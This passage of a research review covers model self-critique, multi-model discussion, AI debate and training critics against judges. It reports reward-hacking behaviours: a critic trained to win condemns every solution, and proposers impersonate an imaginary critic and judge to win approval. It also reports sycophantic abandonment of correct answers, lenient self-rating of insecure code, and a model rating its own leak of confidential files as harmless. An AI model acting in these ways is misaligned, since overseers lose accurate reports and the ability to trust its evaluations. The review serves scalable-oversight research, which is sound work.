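In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, as in the theory behind it, the sender knows the truth. A model that reports numbers faithfully may still miss a bug in a real program or invent one. Severity is also harder to score in real work, because experts may disagree about whether a flaw matters.

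The games also state a payoff in the prompt, whereas a deployed critic's incentives come from its training. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that models hardly changed their messages when told to maximise their payoff, so stating a payoff may have little effect on what models say. To find out how rewarding successful objections changes criticism, researchers have to train a critic with that reward, then measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate on work whose flaws they already know.

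## Models reviewing their own work and discussing each other's without a judge

When a model checks its own answer, or several models compare answers and vote, usually nobody scores their criticism. Their criticism then depends on habits from earlier training, such as a tendency to approve or agree.

### Asking a model to look again

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model revises its answer without new information, such as a test result. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that improvements made with outside feedback don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it unaided. A year later, Tyen and colleagues found that a model might be unable to find an error even if it could fix that error once someone pointed it out.

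Recent results are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Reviewing their own answers lowered the models' accuracy in 20 of 28 cases for reading, 10 of 28 for mathematics and 9 of 26 for causal reasoning. But some models improved a lot, including Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose accuracy on causal reasoning rose from 56% to 84%.

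Whether a second look helps depends partly on A, the share of answers that were right the first time:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A) \times \text{repair rate} - A \times \text{damage rate}$$

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B in reading both had a repair rate of 35%. The 8B model had a damage rate of 19%, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its answers were right initially. The 70B model's damage rate was only 5%, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its answers were already right.

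On a yes-or-no question, changing an answer amounts to flagging it as wrong. The larger Llama was about 6.4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so its changes were nearly as informative as critic B's flags. But only 43% of those changes were improvements, because so few of its first answers were wrong.

The smaller Llama's gain may be weak evidence of its ability to find errors. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) measured 76% accuracy for the same model on the same mathematics benchmark, so many of its first answers in Zhang's run may have failed because of formatting or length limits.

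The wording of a request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to reading questions and asked them to revise, using five different instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral wording lowered it least. When the wording pushed harder for a change, the additional changes spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. This looks like a shift in the criterion for objecting, in which models object more readily without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

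### Going easy on one's own work

A model may also judge the same work differently when that work appears to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* with 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded. In the baseline condition, a user presented the work in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other two conditions, the model rated the work either in the same reply that produced it or when the user asked a follow-up question.

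The main tasks were:

- **Correctness of code.** Models wrote fixes for real software issues and rated them from 0 to 10. The projects' own tests showed which fixes worked.
- **Security of code.** The researchers planted comments that steered models towards insecure code. They kept only the cases in which a model had followed them, then asked it to rate the risk and say whether to approve the code.
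- **Use of a computer.** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 scenarios prepared by the researchers, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- **Leaking documents.** Models handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential files to outsiders.

For the coding task, Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 gave the rating in a follow-up turn and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the fix. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in those two formats, so the drop came from GPT-5 judging work it had just produced, not from the format alone.

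GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken fixes more than its ratings of working ones, so the bias was larger where a warning would have been more useful. In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Some ratings in the computer tasks shifted in the opposite direction, but this was 5 to 10 times less common.

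Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, typically moving average ratings by less than half a point. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference either. The bias was also weaker and less regular when the model hadn't produced the work. When the researchers presented prepared essays to ten models as their own, the models' average harmfulness ratings shifted by anywhere from 0.7 points in their own favour to 2.4 points against, and seven of the ten became harsher.

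A critic that is good at finding other models' mistakes in a fixed set of flawed work may still miss its own mistakes when used for self-review. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating, which avoids most of the problem. They tested only short exchanges, so the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown.

### Exactly three flaws

Another way to counter leniency is to require criticism. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 draft a project plan, name exactly three flaws in it and then revise it. They fixed the number so that the model couldn't simply approve the plan.

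If a model gives three objections to every plan, perfect or terrible, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and the number of objections doesn't help a reader judge the plan. All three objections are spurious if the plan has no real flaws, and the model misses at least five flaws if the plan has eight. The objections may still be useful, because the model may pick out the plan's weakest points, but a reader can't tell from the list whether those points are serious.

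The revised plan beat the draft in all 10 trials. But every trial used the same task, and the judge was also GPT-5, which may prefer longer or more polished text. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the model might name three matters of style just to meet the requirement. The number of flaws named would be informative if the model could answer "no flaws" and did so more often for sound plans.

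### Why discussion may go nowhere on average

In peer discussion, the models usually exchange answers and reasons for a few rounds and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, this exchange doesn't on average move the models towards the right answer.

In their mathematical model, each participant gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, each participant adds 1 to an answer's weight for every participant, including itself, that gave that answer. Suppose three identical participants each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right at first.

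| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each model's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 60%. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Discussion can lead a particular group towards the truth or away from it, but the two effects cancel out over many questions.

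A majority vote among the three first answers raises accuracy from 60% for one model to 64.8%. Voting after one round of discussion gives slightly lower accuracy, 64.2%, because the models have influenced each other and are more likely to make the same mistake.

The theorem assumes that a model's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking the group's combined belief instead of each member's. The more important assumption is that models count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, so the theorem doesn't prove that criticism is useless for models that give good arguments more weight than bad ones.

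To see whether real models behave this way, Choi and colleagues ran groups of five on seven benchmarks. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Alone | Vote without discussion | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of individual members stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But for Qwen on arithmetic, the vote did worse than the theorem would suggest. Its accuracy fell from 99% without discussion to 67% after three rounds, below the 81% that a single copy scored alone.

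### What private critique adds

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for what a model works out for itself after reading its peers, which they call private critique. In the example above, suppose each model also distributes 2 extra units of weight after examining the arguments. If it puts 1.2 units on the right answer, it only repeats its existing 60% belief and nothing changes. If it puts 1.6 units there, its expected chance of being right becomes (3 + 1.8 + 1.6)/10, or 64%. In general, the expected gain from a round is

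$$\frac{\text{critique's weight on the right answer} - \text{its total weight} \times \text{current belief}}{\text{total weight after the round}}$$

Discussion therefore helps only if the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the model already did. Even with the same advantage of 0.4 units in every round, the gains shrink from 4 points in the first round to 2.7 in the second and 2 in the third, because the accumulated weight makes the model harder to move. Meanwhile, the models' answers become more alike. Five models whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count for only about as much as 1.7 independent voters.

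Liu and colleagues also trained models to critique better. They gave a model two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with different answers, and rewarded it for then reaching the right answer. One round of discussion among five conventionally trained copies of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by 0.6 points compared with voting immediately. After the new training, discussion raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 8 points across benchmarks.

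### Abandoning the right answer

Wynn and colleagues measured how often models give up right answers during discussion. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three and ran two rounds of discussion on common-sense questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. Discussion lowered accuracy, compared with an immediate vote, in 21 of 30 combinations of group and task. Common-sense accuracy fell in every group, by 0.8 to 8 points, and the largest drop on any task was 12 points, on general knowledge. Each test used 100 questions, repeated five times, so the smallest differences may be noise.

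Across the groups, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model had given it. A model that is often wrong has good reason to reconsider when two others disagree with it, but these models failed to use the arguments to work out when to give way.

Wynn and colleagues then told the models to maximise a payoff they would earn for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. A payoff stated in the prompt also had little effect in the cheap-talk game of Hasani Balyani and colleagues.

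Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute the problem to sycophancy, a tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy. They put Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning switched off, and Llama-3.3-70B in groups of two or three, and looked at questions on which the models at first disagreed and at least one was right. After five rounds, pairs had failed to agree on the right answer in 55–86% of these cases, and groups of three in 27–52%. These figures include groups that were still disagreeing, so they overstate how often the models agreed on a wrong answer.

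GPT-5-mini then scored how far each model echoed the others without reasoning for itself. On the common-sense questions, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often models abandoned right answers. But the scorer was told to look for models that changed their answers to match others, so the two measures overlap. A model that can't tell which argument is better may also echo the others.

Making the models more or less agreeable helped only a little. Yao, Shang and colleagues wrote eight personas, from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. Two copies of Qwen answered 82.0% to 83.9% of common-sense questions correctly across all persona combinations, and did worst when both were peacemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for a mixed pair of models on harder questions. The best groups often combined agreeable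 and disagreeable members, perhaps because at least one member has to accept corrections.

### Is it the peers or the second look?

A model in a discussion sees its peers' opinions and also gets a second chance to answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these two effects by running ten copies of a model under three conditions. In the first, the copies read each other's answers and shortened reasons. In the second, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the extra text is itself distracting. Each condition ended in a vote after the third round.

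| Task and model | Read peers | Reviewed alone | Read unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Knowledge and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Knowledge and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Knowledge and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

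Reviewing alone beat discussion in every row, though the differences for Llama were too small to rule out chance. Discussion also used two to three times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The models failed in different ways. On knowledge and logic, Qwen adopted its peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time. In mathematics, Ministral did so only 26.5% of the time but still abandoned 70% of its right answers. Its copies also agreed with each other less than when they worked alone, so conformity can't explain those losses. Ministral's replies grew longer when it read its peers' work, and the experiment's length limit may have cut some off before they reached an answer.

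Improving individual answers didn't guarantee a better group vote. In mathematics, Qwen's copies corrected 19% of their wrong answers after reading their peers' and gave up only 7% of their right ones, but the group still did worse than copies reviewing alone. Discussion should therefore be compared with a vote among models that had the same number of attempts, not just with a single first answer.

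### When discussion helps

Discussion helped most clearly in some of Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on school mathematics, and a group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on general knowledge. The weaker models probably learned from the strongest one. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% and 82.6% on these tasks, so anyone who knew it was the best model could have used it alone.

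Mathematics was also the only task on which discussion helped more groups than it harmed, with six of the ten groups improving. This may be because a reader can check a calculation step by step, whereas an argument about common sense often contains little to check.

Choi and colleagues found gains in medicine when they gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. The group scored 84.2% after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82.4% for an immediate vote. Yao, Shang and colleagues also report gains for groups of three. Two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0% on hard questions, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. They didn't test an immediate vote, so voting may account for much of the improvement.

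All these groups used models much weaker than today's best. Larger models may judge arguments better, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training can teach even small models to do so.

### Unable to see the flaw, or unwilling to report it

Khullar and colleagues' design comes closest to separating the two explanations. If a model gives a piece of code a low rating in a new conversation and a high one when the code appears as its own, it can see the flaw. But the high rating doesn't prove that the model is hiding something, because its earlier reasoning may have led it to overlook the flaw in that conversation, as people overlook mistakes in a plan they have committed to.

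The experiments on discussion are harder to interpret, because a model that first gives the right answer may have been guessing. Researchers could ask it the same question 20 times on its own. If it is right 19 times but changes its answer when its peers disagree, conformity is the likely cause. If it is right only 11 times, its first answer may have been a guess. Researchers could also ask again in a new conversation that includes the peers' arguments but not who made them, to see whether the arguments or the social setting changed the model's answer.

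Telling a model where an error is can test whether the model can fix it. If it does, the difficulty was in finding the error or reporting it, and a new conversation can help show which. Prompts that offer a reward for accuracy are a weaker test. When they change nothing, as in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the model may be unable to do better or may not respond to offers of reward.

A model's internal probabilities might reveal doubts it doesn't express. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one model built an answer and another audited it, while an AI judge marked serious failures in their reasoning. The probabilities each model gave to its own words predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.80 for the builder but only 0.63 for the auditor. Low confidence is therefore a weak predictor of failures in an auditor's reasoning, and it can't by itself show that an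 auditor noticed a flaw and didn't report it.

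## Debates between fixed models in front of a judge

Unlike peer discussion, debate has a judge who decides whose criticism is right. Most researchers have tested debate with fixed models. These models argue because they are prompted to, and they aren't trained on the verdict.

The first good results came from tasks where the judge couldn't see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, but the two formats did equally well when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and a stronger model. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% unaided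 to 88%, and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. It did beat consultancy, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

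### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem and didn't make any model defend an answer it rejected. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The two models then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with consultancy, which has no critic.

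The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format. The critic's rates are calculated from the published error counts.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's hit rate | Critic's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
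| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 78% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 47% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 63% | 16% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points when Elasky and colleagues removed instructions telling the judge to be sceptical, because the judge's score without a critic then rose. They treat 7 points as the safer estimate.

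In the three pairings that gained, most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. These approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, and judges didn't reject more correct solutions. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain, since on code, adding a second consultant with its own solution still left judges less accurate than debate did.

### An informative critic can still be useless

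All five critics were informative. Even the gpt-oss critic was about ten times as likely to object to a wrong program as to a correct one. But the gpt-oss judge, seeing only the program, was slightly better than that critic at telling wrong programs from correct ones. It caught about 60% of the wrong programs and rejected about 5% of the correct ones.

Debate therefore helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This condition differs from the usual argument for AI oversight, that checking work is easier than producing it. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in every pairing, including the two in which debate failed.

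A critic's approval can be as useful to a judge as its objections. When Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions on its own, it rejected about 35% of the correct ones. After it saw the critic's opening statement, it rejected about 1%. It also approved somewhat more of the wrong solutions, but the improvement on correct ones clearly outweighed this.

### Claims and testimony

The other condition, that the judge checks the objection instead of summarising it, shows up clearly in two of the debates.

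One contest problem was to construct a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program accepted a total of 3. Without a critic, the Qwen judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out this minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

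On another problem, the gpt-oss judge received an equally good objection. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named this input, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table that listed a nonexistent special rule for 0 and an output of 1, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus label whether judges had done their own checking when they reached correct verdicts. In the three pairings that gained, judges checked in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges seem to have checked less because they had a critic. Nobody compared the labels with human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is large.

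It is less clear that checking caused the gains. In all three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall on code was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must be due to harder questions, since those are the ones critics get wrong. The critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

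The five pairings can't show whether debate needs both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, because both were missing in the same two pairings. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so general ability alone might explain why they succeeded and the others didn't. Elasky and colleagues call their two conditions a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments, not an established law. A further test supports the importance of the critic's advantage. When they replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.

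### One objection was enough

In the three successful pairings, the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who read the whole debate. A single independent critique worked as well as a debate and took less compute.

This doesn't contradict the theory of debate, in which each round narrows the dispute until the judge can check what is left. Here the judge could check the whole solution from the start, and the rebuttals were free-form arguments that didn't have to narrow the dispute.

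Letting the proposer speak again can even lower the judge's score. The June update added competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and task. One of the five was gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer defended it (consultancy), and 0.746 after a debate. The critic only undid the harm from the proposer's defence, but a developer who compared debate only with consultancy would have counted this as a success.

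A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy pushes judges towards approving everything. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the three original successes, so the gains don't depend on the choice of score. The commenter also objected that the setup was a grader with extra steps rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial; the critic was told in its prompt that it would lose if it opposed a solution the judge found correct.

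### People gained and most models did not

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate a scientific or technological development, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They assigned one copy to defend a true statement about it and the other to defend a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

In this format, each debater attacks the other's statement whether it is true or false, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection.

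Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments in five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, 92 people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Accuracy started below 50% because about half the participants held a false belief about the wider topic, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Only 20% of those people chose the true statement at first, and 44% chose it after the debate.

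Another 80 people questioned a single consultant who defended either the true or the false statement. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The case for debate over consultancy is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests, because the groups started from different levels and the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance in groups of this size. An earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

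Combining judgments also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. In a separate version, people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer, but this did not improve accuracy.

AI judges, all weaker than the debaters, gave mixed results. When the prompt planted no belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but none of the other four proprietary models gained significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Among the small open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

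In other runs, the prompt gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but it lowered Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8% when Sonnet 4 had a false belief. These runs are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

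### How both findings can hold

Elasky and colleagues found large gains for some AI judges, while Carro and colleagues found hardly any. The studies' formats explain some of the difference. In the first study, but not the second, a judge could benefit simply by noticing whether the critic agreed, since the critic was usually right.

The tasks also differed in what judges could check. A judge can trace a program on a suggested input or compare a puzzle solution with the examples, but it can't work out by reasoning what American aviation policy was in the 1970s. Unless it already knows, it can only weigh one debater's account against the other's.

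Most of the AI judges already knew which statement was true. The proprietary models chose it 85–93% of the time before reading anything, so the debaters had little to teach them. The small open models had more to learn but seem to have been poor at weighing the arguments. People knew little about the topics and could make some use of what they read. This fits Elasky and colleagues' two conditions. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. But they didn't vary the gap on its own, and people differ from language models in much more than ability. GPT-5.2 also gained despite starting at 85%, so prior knowledge can't fully explain the results.

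Judges that can't weigh opposing arguments may do better with a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weakest judge did 6.3% better when two models worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated it. Two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

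### Rhetoric that moves human judges

Judges who learn from the content of arguments can also respond to features unrelated to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested this with 68 debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical strategy: relying on information introduced early, arguing at greater length, including a logical fallacy or using impressive jargon. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story.

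Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit. The four strategies raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the right person or the wrong one. Individually, their estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

The researchers showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, not the average effect of jargon or padding, and are a poor estimate of how often ordinary debates mislead people. They are closer to what might happen if training favoured whatever moved an AI judge, since arguments selected for their effect on models also influenced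 people.

The opponent also could not point out fallacies or ask what the jargon meant, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. A live opponent might have reduced the effect, since people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

People were also right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study treats this as an effect of speaking order, but it used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so two of the stories may have been harder.

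### Critics that never learn from winning

In all these experiments, the critic's prompt defined winning, but the critic was not trained on the judge's verdicts. The low false-alarm rates in Elasky and colleagues' study therefore don't show how those critics would behave after thousands of rewards for persuading a judge.

Khan and colleagues came closest to applying such pressure. They had a debater write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive one. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. These results are encouraging for debate, but picking from 16 drafts can only find arguments that the model was already fairly likely to write, while training can make rare arguments common. The debaters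 also had to support their claims with quotations from the story, which a program checked, and many real disputes have no such text to check claims against.

The code debates show how a trained critic might mislead a judge. Critics wrongly objected to a correct program in 3–11% of cases, compared with 1–2% for the puzzles. They usually did so by tracing the program incorrectly. In one debate, the critic left out a step that lowered a counter, concluded that the program gave the wrong output, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step. An invented rule for a puzzle soon fails when checked against the examples, but a false trace looks convincing to a judge that doesn't run the code. If a critic were rewarded for winning, training would reinforce the false traces that fooled the judge and discourage the rest.

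## Training critics to persuade a judge

In 2026, two teams trained critics on a judge's verdicts and recorded how this affected their criticism. Earlier work gave some reason for optimism. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But those debaters defended assigned answers, whereas in the 2026 experiments a proposer wrote its own solution to a mathematics problem, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected that solution.

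### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues used the harder problems from a competition mathematics collection. Qwen3-30B was both proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, was the judge. In the short version, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critic, and the critic replied again. For comparison, the team also trained proposers without a critic, rewarding some for the judge's approval and others for matching the correct answer.

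Proposers became more accurate on new problems in every version. With the Llama judge, proposers in both debate versions ended up more accurate than those trained on approval alone, but less accurate than those trained on true answers.

The judge, however, got much worse after the first 50 training steps of the long version, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotive language. The critic often said in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

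Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. First, the critic always gains from a rejection and never from honesty, an incentive that makes a critic's verdict worthless in cheap-talk theory. Second, the critic speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether either change would keep working or whether the critic would find another weakness.

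The ranking of the methods is weakly supported because it comes from one random seed and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the approval-only ones. The change in the critic is better supported because it appeared with both judges.

### Debate with a shorter leash

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their experiment in August 2026. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. When the judge's votes gave the proposer a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

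| What the proposer's reward depended on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on true answers. The 2-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

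After accuracy peaked, the judge's approval kept rising without a critic, while accuracy fell. With one, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before. A developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak slightly.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why one judge held up and the other didn't.

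| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the critic's text | 768 tokens per turn | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Critic's turns | One or two | One |
| Room for the proposer to improve | Little | More |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed fairly reliable |
| Proposer's accuracy | Kept rising | Rose, then held |

### What approval teaches without a critic

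In the DeepMind runs without a critic, the proposer learned to write the other participants' lines. In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive later in the afternoon.

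The solution also contained remarks from an imaginary critic who could find no flaw and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean. The real judge approved the solution. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This is judge hacking by the proposer, and other researchers have produced it with much smaller models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, with little room to reason. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of other models from three families, all of which had to approve an answer, also accepted more of the wrong answers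 after training (55%, up from 44%).

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against various judges, in 12 pairings. Judge approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while approval reached 100%. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but made no clear difference to the smaller one, so the judges alone don't explain why accuracy improved so little.

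Kenton and colleagues argue that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it is training. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own quality matters more than the gap in ability between judge and model. Better judges were fooled less severely, and two planned comparisons went against the idea that the gap determines how quickly hacking develops. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all of the judges were larger than the models they judged.

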